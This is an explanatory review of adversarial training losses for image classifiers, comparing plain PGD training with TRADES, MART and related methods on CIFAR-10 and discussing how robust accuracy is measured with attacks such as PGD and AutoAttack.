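# Do TRADES, MART and other adversarial training losses beat plain PGD training under matched settings?

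## How adversarial training works and how its results are measured

Adversarial training teaches an image classifier to keep its answer when someone makes small, deliberate changes to the input. Ordinary classifiers have very little resistance to such changes. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a small network on handwritten digits until it labelled 99.2% of unseen images correctly. A one-step attack on those images reduced its accuracy to 6.4%. Their remedy was to attack the network throughout training and fit it to the altered images. This method, usually called PGD adversarial training or plain PGD training, is still the baseline for newer methods. Since 2019 many researchers have kept the method but replaced its loss function, the quantity that training minimizes. The best-known replacements are TRADES and MART.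 Researchers disagree about how much of the reported gain comes from the new losses rather than from other changes made at the same time.

An adversarial example is an input that lies very close to a correctly classified image and that the classifier nevertheless gets wrong. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the formal version. Let $g$ be a classifier that assigns a score $g_k$ to each class $k$, and let $x$ be an image that $g$ correctly puts in class $c$. Then $z$ is an adversarial example for $x$ if

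$$\arg\max_k g_k(z) \neq c, \qquad d(x,z) \le \epsilon, \qquad z \in [0,1]^d.$$

The last condition requires $z$ to be a valid image, with every pixel value between 0 and 1. The distance $d$ is usually the largest change to any single pixel value (the $\ell_\infty$ distance), and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation radius. At the common radius of 8/255, each colour value may change by at most 8 levels in either direction on a scale from 0 to 255. All 3,072 colour values in a 32 × 32 image may change at once. Researchers choose the radius so that no allowed change should alter the true label.

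### The training objective and one PGD step

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $y$ for the correct label of $x$, $S$ for the set of allowed changes and $L$ for the cross-entropy loss, which is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The inner maximisation is an attack that searches for the allowed change $\delta$ that most increases the current network's loss. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the images that the attack produced. If the loss were close to zero at the true inner maximum, no allowed change could fool the network. This guarantee depends on finding the true maximum, which nobody can do exactly for a network of useful size.

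Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard approximation. It starts from a random point in the allowed set and repeats one short update. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, use the form below, with $\alpha$ as the step size:

$$\tilde\delta = \delta^{(t)} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L\big), \qquad \delta^{(t+1)} = \max\big(\min(\tilde\delta, \epsilon), -\epsilon\big).$$

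Suppose a colour value is 120 in the original image and earlier steps have raised it to 127. The attack computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows whether raising each pixel value would raise the loss. Here the gradient is positive, so the attack raises the value by the full step of 2 levels, to 129. That is 9 levels from the original, one more than the radius permits, so the projection reduces the value to 128. The attack updates all 3,072 values this way in parallel, and a further clip keeps each between 0 and 255. Because the attack uses only the gradient's sign, every value with a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount, however small its gradient is. Ten steps of 2 levels total 20, enough to move a value across the whole allowed range of 16.

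Once the attack has finished, the training code treats the altered image as fixed and takes one gradient step on the weights. Mądry and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem, by which the gradient at an inner maximiser gives a valid descent direction for the whole min-max problem if certain conditions hold. They do not strictly hold here, since the networks are not smooth everywhere and PGD finds only approximate maxima. The evidence that the method still works is that the loss on adversarial images fell steadily in Mądry and colleagues' runs. Adversarial training needs more computation than ordinary training, because a ten-step attack adds ten forward and backward passes to the usual one.

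### The usual testbed

Most comparisons between losses use CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes such as "deer" and "truck". The radius is 8/255. The network is either a ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network with shortcut connections between layers, or a Wide ResNet, which has more channels per layer. WRN-28-10, a common Wide ResNet, has 36 million parameters. The attack used during training, called PGD-10, takes 10 steps of 2/255.

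This set-up has hardly changed in years. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) trains ResNet-18 and WRN-34-10 against PGD-10 at 8/255, with plain PGD training, TRADES and MART as the three base methods. The appendix of *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) lists nearly the same attack under "common experimental settings". This consistency gives readers many results on the same images at the same radius, but it also means that most of what we know about these losses comes from one small dataset.

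### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the upper bound

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind the field's main leaderboard, defines robust accuracy as the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under every allowed change. Computing that share exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. In practice, researchers run an attack and report the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly, so a robust accuracy figure means little without the name of the attack.

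Robust accuracy measured with an attack is an upper bound on the true value. A successful attack proves that the classifier is not robust on an image by producing an altered version that it gets wrong. But the measure counts an image as robust whenever the attack fails, even if the attack missed an adversarial example within the radius. Certified methods prove a lower bound instead, but Croce and colleagues leave them out of their benchmark because that bound is often far below the true value.

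The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 87.3% accuracy on clean images, 50.0% under a 7-step PGD attack like the one used in its training, and 45.8% under PGD-20. The 13 extra attack steps therefore lowered the same network's measured accuracy by 4.2 points. Smaller changes to the test also affect the results. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) dropped one component from the standard attack and ran the others for fewer steps, and its figures came out about 0.5 points above the leaderboard's. The paper used the same test for all its models, so its own comparisons are valid, but comparing its figures with the leaderboard's would overstate progress by about half a point.

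Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on a model's true robust accuracy, so the difference between two models' measured accuracies does not bound the true difference. If an attack misses more adversarial examples on one model than on the other, that model can look more robust even when it isn't. A fair comparison of two losses therefore requires testing both models with the same attack, but this is not enough if the attack is weak.

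### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to give the field a test that is strong and needs no tuning. They traced failures of ordinary PGD to two sources. One is the fixed step size: the loss soon stops rising, and extra steps then add little, so the number of steps is a poor guide to an attack's strength. The other is the cross-entropy loss. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant changes none of its decisions, but it pushes the predicted probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the gradient rounds to zero, and PGD has nothing to follow. (This is one form of gradient masking.)

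Their answer to the fixed step is Auto-PGD, or APGD. It begins with a step of twice the radius and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, it halves the step and restarts from the best point so far. AutoAttack combines two versions of APGD with two attacks of a different kind:

- APGD on the cross-entropy loss, with one run of 100 steps.
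- APGD on the targeted "difference of logits ratio" loss. This loss takes the gap between the score of the correct class and that of a chosen wrong class, and divides it by a gap between other scores of the same network, so that rescaling the scores has no effect. The attack tries nine wrong classes, which on CIFAR-10 is all of them, with 100 steps each.
- Targeted FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a given wrong label. It succeeds if that change fits within the radius.
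- Square Attack, a random search that sees only the network's output scores and uses no gradients. It gets 5,000 queries per image.

AutoAttack runs its four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the earlier attacks failed to break, and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. A CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues classified 44.75%, 44.28%, 44.75% and 53.10% of images correctly under the four attacks run separately. Its accuracy under all four combined was 44.04%, because the attacks do not all break the same images. The published figure for that model was 47.04%. Across 49 models from recent papers, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one, and the drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13.

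AutoAttack's figure is still an upper bound on robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues describe a model whose accuracy was 18.50% under AutoAttack but fell to 7.40% when they ran Square Attack with 30 random restarts. They now flag any model on which Square Attack, AutoAttack's gradient-free component, finds noticeably more adversarial examples than the gradient attacks did. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) separately argues that AutoAttack's changes at 8/255 are so conspicuous that simple detectors catch nearly all of them. This affects how well the test represents a real attacker, but it matters much less when comparing two losses under the same test.

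Not everyone uses AutoAttack as the main test. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) traces the term "robust accuracy", meaning accuracy under fixed-step PGD, to Mądry and colleagues. Many tables still label PGD-20 accuracy this way.

### The settings that papers vary

Two papers can use the same dataset, network and radius and still train very differently. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang et al., 2020) tabulated the training settings of 21 methods on CIFAR-10 and found them highly inconsistent. Five kinds of setting come up repeatedly in the dispute over losses.

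The learning-rate schedule sets how large the weight updates are and when they shrink. Mądry and colleagues trained for 200 epochs (passes through the data) and cut the rate at epochs 100 and 150. The original TRADES code cuts it at epoch 75 and stops training one epoch later.

Weight decay pulls all weights towards zero at every update, which helps keep the network from fitting its training images too closely. The values in the 21 papers are 1 × 10⁻⁴, 2 × 10⁻⁴ and 5 × 10⁻⁴.

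A batch normalisation layer rescales a network's internal signals using their mean and variance. In "train" mode it calculates these from the current batch of images, and in "eval" mode it uses stored running averages. The TRADES code uses eval mode when generating adversarial examples, while Rice and colleagues use train mode.

Researchers choose which saved copy of the network, or checkpoint, to use for the final test. They can use the last checkpoint, the one with the best robust accuracy on the test set, or the one with the best robust accuracy on separate validation images. The choice matters because robust accuracy tends to fall late in training, which is called robust overfitting.

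Extra data means training images from outside CIFAR-10, often 500,000 images from a larger web collection, labeled by an ordinary classifier. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020), adding such data alone raised the robust accuracy of plain PGD training from 50.80% to 58.41%.

Recent papers still use different training settings. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses 150 epochs for plain PGD training and 100 for TRADES in one CIFAR-10 set-up. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) uses a weight decay of 2 × 10⁻⁵, a fifth of the lowest value that Pang and colleagues listed.

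### What "matched" can mean

To compare losses under matched settings, researchers train two models with the same network and training images, one with the cross-entropy loss of plain PGD training and the other with a loss variant. They then test both with the same attack at the same radius. The question is whether the second model's robust accuracy is higher by more than the variation between repeated runs, and how its clean accuracy changes.

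For the remaining settings, "matched" can reasonably mean either identical settings, where both losses get the same schedule, weight decay and so on, or equal tuning, where each loss gets its own best settings, found with the same amount of search and towards the same goal.

Giving two methods identical settings can produce a different winner from tuning each one separately. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) compared two optimisers (the rules that update a network's weights), Nesterov and AdamW, on a CIFAR-10 Wide ResNet, with the learning rate tuned for each. Nesterov won, with 3.76% test error against 4.07%. After a small change to the network's last block, Nesterov's error rose to 7.26% and AdamW won with 4.20%. When the researchers then increased Nesterov's learning rate gradually over the first 1,000 steps, its error fell to 3.78% and it won again. Using the same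 schedule for both, without this warm-up, would have favoured the wrong method. The researchers conclude that the tuning procedure is part of the method being compared.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar view from work on language models. The best weight decay was about 0.6 for one optimiser and 0.1 for a close relative, so using the same value for both would have put at least one of them at a disadvantage. The paper also attributes many reported twofold speed-ups to poorly tuned baselines.

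It is hard to tune the methods equally because they have different settings. TRADES has a weight β that trades clean accuracy against robustness. Plain PGD training has no such weight, but its training radius can serve a similar purpose, since it need not equal the test radius. Gowal and colleagues tried this on a WRN-28-10 without extra data. With a training radius of 8/255 for both methods, TRADES reached 51.91% robust accuracy and plain PGD training reached 50.80%. When they raised the training radius for plain PGD to 9.6/255 and kept the test radius at 8/255, it reached 51.81%. This reduced TRADES's lead from 1.11 points to 0.10, less than the ±0.23 points by which ten repeated runs of the baseline varied. They found that TRADES did not gain in the same way from a larger radius.

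## The case for a better loss: TRADES and MART

The papers that introduced TRADES and MART reported far larger leads over plain PGD training than Gowal and colleagues found. Under PGD-20 on CIFAR-10, TRADES led by more than nine points in 2019 and MART by about eight in 2020. Each paper also argued that cross-entropy on adversarial images might be the wrong quantity to minimise. The TRADES paper based this on a theorem about two kinds of error, and the MART paper on an experiment with training images that the network misclassifies.

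### Two kinds of error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, derive TRADES from a simple identity. They work with two classes, −1 and +1. The network gives each image $x$ a score $f(x)$, whose sign is the predicted class, so the prediction is right when $f(x)y > 0$. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the score is zero. The identity is

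$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{rob}}(f) = \mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{nat}}(f) + \mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{bdy}}(f).$$

The robust error $\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{rob}}$ is the share of images that the network gets wrong under some allowed change. The natural error $\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{nat}}$ is the share of images that it gets wrong with no change. The boundary error $\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{bdy}}$ is the share of images that it gets right but that lie within $\epsilon$ of the decision boundary. Robust error is the sum of natural error and boundary error. Leaving an image unchanged is allowed, so every image the network already gets wrong counts towards robust error. An image it gets right counts only if it lies within $\epsilon$ of the boundary.

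The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues has a clean accuracy of 87.3%, so its natural error is 12.7%. Its accuracy under PGD-20 is 45.8%, so its robust error is at least 54.2%. The boundary error, the difference between them, is at least 41.5%, more than three times the natural error. Plain PGD training lowers both natural and boundary error through a single term, so there is no direct way to weight one against the other.

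Zhang and colleagues argue that such a weight is necessary because the two errors can conflict. In their toy example, inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the true label flips after every stretch of length $\epsilon$. A classifier that follows every flip has a natural error of 0, but its robust error is 100% because every input is within $\epsilon$ of a flip. A classifier that always answers +1 is wrong half the time, but it has no boundary, so its robust error is also 50%. The example proves that a conflict is possible, but it models CIFAR-10 less well because it depends on allowed changes that alter the true label, and researchers choose the radius to avoid such changes.

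### The surrogate bound

Error rates count mistakes, and a count has no useful gradient. Training therefore needs a smooth stand-in, or surrogate: a function $\phi$ of the margin $f(x)y$ that is large when the answer is wrong. One example is the hinge loss, $\phi(a) = \max(1-a, 0)$. Zhang and colleagues require $\phi$ to be "classification-calibrated", which roughly means that driving the surrogate loss to its minimum also gives the best possible classifier. If $\phi$ is also never negative and $\phi(0) \ge 1$, then their Theorem 3.1 holds for every classifier, every data distribution and every $\lambda > 0$:

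$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{rob}}(f) - \mathcal{R}^*_{\mathrm{nat}} \;\le\; \psi^{-1}\big(\mathcal{R}_\phi(f) - \mathcal{R}^*_\phi\big) + \mathbb{E}\max_{X' \in B(X,\epsilon)} \phi\big(f(X')f(X)/\lambda\big).$$

The left side is the robust error minus $\mathcal{R}^*_{\mathrm{nat}}$, the lowest natural error that any classifier could reach. The first term on the right depends only on unaltered images. The function $\psi^{-1}$ converts the amount by which the surrogate loss $\mathcal{R}_\phi$ exceeds its minimum $\mathcal{R}^*_\phi$ into an error rate. For the hinge loss, this conversion leaves the amount unchanged. The last term is large when some allowed change to an image moves the score towards the other side of the boundary.

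The proof uses a known result on calibrated losses to bound the natural error by the first term. For the boundary error, it drops the requirement that the network be right on $X$, which can only raise the probability. This leaves the probability that some $X'$ within the radius gets a different answer from $X$. Replacing this yes-or-no event with $\phi(f(X')f(X)/\lambda)$ can only raise the value again, because $\phi$ is at least 1 wherever the two scores have opposite signs.

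The last term no longer contains the label $Y$. It compares the network's output on the altered image with its output on the original, so it would be small even for a network that gives the same wrong output on both. This is the main difference from plain PGD training, whose objective $\mathbb{E}\max\phi(f(X')Y)$ compares the network's output on every altered image with the label. That objective is also an upper bound on the robust error, but Zhang and colleagues argue that the bound may be loose on complex problems and may not capture the trade-off.

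A companion theorem constructs a distribution, a classifier and a value of $\lambda$ for which the two sides of the TRADES bound nearly meet, so no better bound of this form can hold in general. This worst-case result doesn't establish how close the bound is on real images. Zhang and colleagues also measured the gap on a small problem, telling handwritten 1s from 3s. With $\lambda = 2$, the right side exceeded the left by only 0.0067. But the network's robust accuracy was 99.43%, so the left side was 0.0057 and the bound was more than twice the quantity it bounds. Because this task is so easy, I would not infer much from it about classifying photographs into ten classes.

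### From the theorem to the algorithm

The loss that people now call TRADES, for one image with any number of classes, is

$$\mathrm{CE}(p(x), y) + \beta \max_{x' \in B(x,\epsilon)} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

Here $p(x)$ is the list of probabilities the network assigns to the classes. CE is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the true class's probability. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one list of probabilities is from another and equals zero only if they match. The weight $\beta$ is $1/\lambda$ in the original notation.

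Several steps between the theorem and this formula are heuristic:

- Zhang and colleagues drop $\psi^{-1}$ "for simplicity of implementation" and rely on $\lambda$ to make up for it.
- They replace the two-class surrogate with a multi-class loss and move $1/\lambda$ from inside the function to the front. Theorem 3.1 does not cover either change.
- They approximate the inner maximum with PGD and alternate between attacking the images and updating the weights, as plain PGD training does.

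The formula in the paper also differs slightly from the usual one, which uses KL divergence. The paper's second term is a general multi-class loss between the two predictions, with cross-entropy as the example. Cross-entropy between $p(x)$ and $p(x')$ equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of $p(x)$, which measures how spread out the clean prediction is. The attack is the same for both versions because the entropy does not depend on $x'$, but the training updates can differ because it depends on the weights. The theory therefore motivates a loss with one term for accuracy and one for consistency, but it does not guarantee that TRADES will outperform plain PGD training on CIFAR-10.

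The inner attack maximises the KL term because the TRADES objective takes its maximum over that term. This attack searches for the altered image on which the predicted class probabilities differ most from those on the clean image. An attack on cross-entropy would search for the altered image on which the true class gets the lowest probability, which may be a different image. The KL term also doesn't use labels, so it can be used to train on unlabelled images.

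It does need a push to get started. At $x' = x$ the two predictions are identical, the divergence is at its minimum of zero, and its gradient is zero too. PGD steps by the gradient's sign, which is zero here, so an attack that began exactly at $x$ would stay there for all ten steps, and TRADES would turn into ordinary training on clean images. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*, give a formula that makes this concrete. For a small change $\delta$,

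$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top F(x)\,\delta,$$

where the matrix $F(x)$, the Fisher information, records how sensitive the network's probabilities are to each direction of change. The gradient is then about $F(x)\delta$, which vanishes at $\delta = 0$ and is generally nonzero as soon as $\delta$ is. TRADES therefore begins by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, about a quarter of one colour level out of 255. That is enough, since even a tiny gradient has a sign and produces a full step. Cross-entropy against the label normally has a nonzero gradient at $x$ itself, so plain PGD training uses its random start for variety and not out of necessity.

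The rest of a training update runs as in plain PGD training. Ten attack steps of size 0.007 increase the KL term within a radius of 0.031, and the weight update then uses both terms of the loss.

Papers differ in how they order the arguments of the KL term. *SORA* (2026) uses the usual order, $\mathrm{KL}(p(x)\,\|\,p(x'))$, as above, while a TRADES-style loss in *MLS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI systems design machine-learning methods, puts $p(x')$ first. Zhang and colleagues allow both, but the order changes the value of the loss. For $p(x) = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$ and $p(x') = (0.4, 0.5, 0.1)$, the divergence is 0.208 in the usual order and 0.234 in the reverse order, which changes the loss by 0.15 when $\beta = 6$. Two implementations called "TRADES with $\beta = 6$" may therefore be slightly different methods.

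### MART and the images the network gets wrong

TRADES gives its consistency term the same weight for every image. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) question this in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*. Adversarial examples are defined only for correctly classified images, but plain PGD training also perturbs images the network misclassifies.

To find out whether these images matter, Wang and colleagues first trained an 8-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with plain PGD training (PGD-10 at 8/255). The network misclassified 13% of the clean training images. Wang and colleagues took those images as one subset and an equal number of correctly classified images as another. They then retrained the same network several times, each time treating one of the subsets differently, and tested it with PGD-20.

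When they left the misclassified images unperturbed, robust accuracy fell drastically, but doing the same to the correctly classified images had only a slight effect. Next they perturbed all the images but used FGSM, a weaker one-step attack, on one subset. This barely changed the result when the subset was the misclassified images, but tended to reduce robustness when it was the correctly classified ones. Finally they added a KL consistency term to the loss for one subset. This helped in both cases, but considerably more for the misclassified images. They concluded that for misclassified images, the loss in the outer minimisation matters and the strength of the inner attack does not.

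The effect in this experiment might come from difficulty rather than misclassification, because misclassified training images are also the hardest ones and the comparison subset wasn't matched for difficulty. Another result in the paper fits poorly with the drastic fall. Max-margin adversarial training (MMA), a method by Ding and colleagues, trains on misclassified images without perturbing them, yet in Wang and colleagues' comparison it reached 48.33% under PGD-20, slightly above the 47.55% of plain PGD training. But MMA also adapts the radius to each image, which could offset any harm from leaving misclassified images unperturbed.

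The MART loss starts from a count of errors. Let $h(x)$ be the predicted class, and let $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equal 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. For each image Wang and colleagues want to minimise

$$\mathbf{1}\big(h(x') \neq y\big) + \mathbf{1}\big(h(x) \neq h(x')\big)\cdot \mathbf{1}\big(h(x) \neq y\big).$$

The first part is the ordinary robust error. The product adds a consistency penalty only when the network misclassifies the clean image. When the network classifies the clean image correctly, its prediction matches the label, so the robust error already counts any change from that prediction and the penalty would be redundant.

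They then replace each of the three indicators with something smooth. For the robust error they use a "boosted" cross-entropy,

$$\mathrm{BCE}(p(x'), y) = -\ln p_y(x') - \ln\Big(1 - \max_{k \neq y} p_k(x')\Big),$$

whose extra term grows as the strongest wrong class gains probability. (BCE usually stands for binary cross-entropy, which is a different loss.) KL divergence stands in for a change of answer, as in TRADES. For "the network gets the clean image wrong" they use $1 - p_y(x)$, the probability that the network withholds from the true class, so the penalty fades in gradually and has no hard threshold. The result is

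$$\mathrm{BCE}(p(x'), y) + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)\cdot\big(1 - p_y(x)\big).$$

MART's $\lambda$ multiplies the consistency term, so it corresponds to $\beta$ in TRADES and not to the $\lambda$ of Zhang and colleagues.

MART uses the same cross-entropy attack as plain PGD training. Wang and colleagues tried a KL attack in its place and saw no benefit. TRADES uses a KL attack because it follows from the objective.

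The MART paper's ablations, on a ResNet-18 under PGD-20, indicate that every component contributes. Removing the KL term, the factor $1 - p_y(x)$ or both lowered robust accuracy. The factor helped throughout training, while the KL term mainly limited overfitting after epoch 80. Replacing the boosted cross-entropy with ordinary cross-entropy also lowered robust accuracy substantially. The paper justifies the boosted term's exact form only as "just a simple boost that works well in our experiments", and the term applies to all images, whether or not the network misclassifies them. Some of MART's measured gain therefore comes from a stronger margin penalty and not from the special treatment of misclassified images that the paper emphasizes.

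### Two images under three losses

A small calculation makes the differences easier to see. Take three classes, with class 1 as the true one, and use the same altered image for all three losses. (In real training TRADES would run its own attack and might find a different one.) On image A the network is right until the attack:

$$p(x) = (0.7,\, 0.2,\, 0.1), \qquad p(x') = (0.4,\, 0.5,\, 0.1).$$

The plain PGD loss depends only on the probability of the true class on $x'$, so it is $-\ln 0.4 = 0.92$. For TRADES with $\beta = 6$, the clean term is $-\ln 0.7 = 0.36$ and the consistency term is $6 \times 0.208 = 1.25$, for a total of 1.61. For MART with $\lambda = 5$, the boosted cross-entropy is $-\ln 0.4 - \ln(1 - 0.5) = 1.61$ and the consistency term is $5 \times 0.208 \times 0.3 = 0.31$, for a total of 1.92.

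On image B the network is wrong from the start, and the attack makes it more so:

$$p(x) = (0.3,\, 0.6,\, 0.1), \qquad p(x') = (0.15,\, 0.75,\, 0.10).$$

The divergence is now only 0.074. The losses are 1.90 for plain PGD training, $1.20 + 0.44 = 1.65$ for TRADES and $3.28 + 0.26 = 3.54$ for MART.

Training follows gradients, so loss values alone can mislead. The table also gives the "pull" on $x'$, which is how strongly a gradient step would raise the true class's score on the altered image, before softmax turns scores into probabilities. The pull is $1 - p_1(x')$ for cross-entropy and the weight times $(p_1(x) - p_1(x'))$ for the KL term.

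| Loss | Image A: value | Image A: pull on $x'$ | Image B: value | Image B: pull on $x'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD training | 0.92 | 0.60 | 1.90 | 0.85 |
| TRADES ($\beta = 6$) | 1.61 | 1.80 | 1.65 | 0.90 |
| MART ($\lambda = 5$) | 1.92 | 1.45 | 3.54 | 1.83 |

Plain PGD training pulls the prediction on every altered image towards the label, and somewhat harder when the prediction is further off. TRADES pulls it towards the network's own prediction on the clean image. This pull is strong on image A, where the attack changed the prediction, and half as strong on image B, where the clean prediction was already wrong. If the clean and altered predictions on image B matched exactly, this pull would be zero, and only the clean cross-entropy would move the network towards the right class. MART pulls harder on image B than on image A.

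The margin term accounts for a little under half of MART's extra pull over plain PGD training (0.40 of 0.85 on image A and 0.45 of 0.98 on image B). This is consistent with the ablation in which ordinary cross-entropy did clearly worse.

The calculation also shows that TRADES and MART produce larger gradients on these images than plain PGD training does, which makes it harder to match settings. Multiplying a loss by a constant $c$ has the same effect on gradient descent as multiplying the learning rate by $c$ and dividing the weight decay by $c$. Giving the three losses the same learning rate and weight decay therefore doesn't give them the same balance between fitting images and shrinking weights.

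### Relatives and successors

Many other losses combine the same ingredients. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, put several of them into one expression, the clean loss plus a weighted difference:

$$\ell(x) + \beta\,\big[\ell(x') - \ell(x)\big].$$

With $\beta = 1$, the clean loss cancels and plain PGD training remains. With $\beta = 1/2$, clean and adversarial images count equally, and $\beta = 0$ gives ordinary training. TRADES replaces the bracket with a KL divergence. On this view, TRADES changes how training measures the damage an attack does and allows weights above 1.

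Logit pairing, which predates TRADES, adds the squared distance between the network's outputs on $x$ and $x'$ to a cross-entropy loss. Adversarial logit pairing (ALP) computes the cross-entropy on $x'$, while clean logit pairing (CLP) computes it on $x$. CLP resembles TRADES, but it uses squared distance instead of KL and attacks the cross-entropy instead of the KL term. Zhang and colleagues stress how TRADES differs from ALP, whose distance term has no theoretical guarantee.

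Research on newer variants casts doubt on the consistency idea itself. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* reports that, after plain PGD training, a ResNet-18's scores on test images changed less under attack when the attack succeeded than when it failed. If that holds generally, requiring even more consistency on the hard images, as MART does, is the wrong goal. The paper's own loss, RPAT, takes a point $\tilde{x} = x + \alpha(x' - x)$ on the line between the clean image $x$ and the attacked image $x'$, and penalises the network if its scores $z$ do not change at an even rate along that line.

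In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) report a related result for images that the network classifies correctly but that an attack of only 0.8/255 can make it misclassify. Reducing the perturbation on these images during training hardly affected robustness, and some settings improved clean accuracy. Their baseline already trained on misclassified images without perturbing them, which had badly hurt robustness in MART's preliminary experiment. The two studies used different networks, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but they make it harder to say which images should be treated differently.

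In *MLS-Bench*, an AI agent running Qwen 3.6 Plus designed a loss called "Robust Focal TRADES", which keeps the KL attack and weights the adversarial terms by $w = 1 - p_y(x')$. This weight resembles MART's but depends on the altered image instead of the clean one. Among the designs of five models, Robust Focal TRADES was the best on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and the worst on the handwritten digits of MNIST.

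| Method | Loss for one image | The attack maximises |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD training | $\mathrm{CE}(p(x'), y)$ | CE |
| ALP | $\mathrm{CE}(p(x'), y) + \lambda \lVert p(x') - p(x) \rVert_2^2$ | CE |
| CLP | $\mathrm{CE}(p(x), y) + \lambda \lVert p(x') - p(x) \rVert_2^2$ | CE |
| TRADES | $\mathrm{CE}(p(x), y) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p(x) \parallel p(x'))$ | KL |
| MMA | $\mathrm{CE}(p(x'), y)$ if $h(x) = y$, otherwise $\mathrm{CE}(p(x), y)$ | CE, with a separate radius for each image |
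| MART | $\mathrm{BCE}(p(x'), y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p(x) \parallel p(x'))\,(1 - p_y(x))$ | CE |
| RPAT (2025) | $\mathrm{CE}(p(x'), y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{MSE}\big(\tfrac{z(\tilde{x}) - z(x)}{\alpha},\, \tfrac{z(x') - z(\tilde{x})}{1 - \alpha}\big)$ | CE |
| Robust Focal TRADES (2026) | $\mathrm{CE}(p(x), y) + w\,\mathrm{CE}(p(x'), y) + 6w\,\mathrm{KL}(p(x') \parallel p(x))$ | KL |

The logit-pairing rows follow Wang and colleagues' MART paper, which writes the distance in terms of probabilities. MSE is the mean squared error.

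Other methods keep the outer loss and change the attack. Wei and colleagues, for instance, maximise the sum of cross-entropy and KL to produce $x'$, then train with ordinary cross-entropy on clean and altered images together. MART's ablation gives some reason to doubt that this helps, since switching the attack from cross-entropy to KL brought no improvement, but Wang and colleagues did not test the sum.

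### What the TRADES paper reported

In their main result, Zhang and colleagues report a robust accuracy of 56.61% for TRADES with $\beta = 6$, against 47.04% for the model of Mądry and colleagues. Both figures are for CIFAR-10 under PGD-20 with a radius of 0.031, just below 8/255, and the TRADES network is a WRN-34-10. Raising the number of attack steps from 20 to 1,000 lowered TRADES's robust accuracy only to 56.43%. Its clean accuracy was 84.92%, against 87.30% for the Mądry model. With $\beta = 1$, TRADES had the higher clean accuracy, 88.64%, but its robust accuracy was 49.14%, a lead of only 2.1 points.

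This comparison is not matched because, according to the paper's appendix, the 47.04% comes from an earlier evaluation by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, not from a network that Zhang and colleagues trained. For a different experiment, Zhang and colleagues did train a WRN-34-10 with Mądry and colleagues' method, and it reached 85.49% clean and 47.66% robust accuracy. The lead over that network is still 8.95 points, so using the earlier figure explains little of the lead.

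A less famous row in the same results is closer to a controlled test. Zhang and colleagues retrained an older method by Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, whose regulariser compares the prediction on $x'$ with the label. They used the same network, batch size and learning rate as for TRADES, and generated the adversarial images with multi-step PGD on cross-entropy. The older method reached 85.25% clean and 45.89% robust accuracy. TRADES had 10.7 points higher robust accuracy at nearly the same clean accuracy. This is the best evidence in the paper that comparing $p(x')$ with $p(x)$ instead of the label improves robustness. That evidence would be weaker if only the TRADES figure came from the best checkpoint of its run.

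Wang and colleagues, who built MART on the TRADES code, state that the robustness reported in the TRADES paper is the best that occurred during training. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) points out a second, smaller discrepancy in the test itself, where the TRADES code starts PGD from a random point, contrary to the paper's description.

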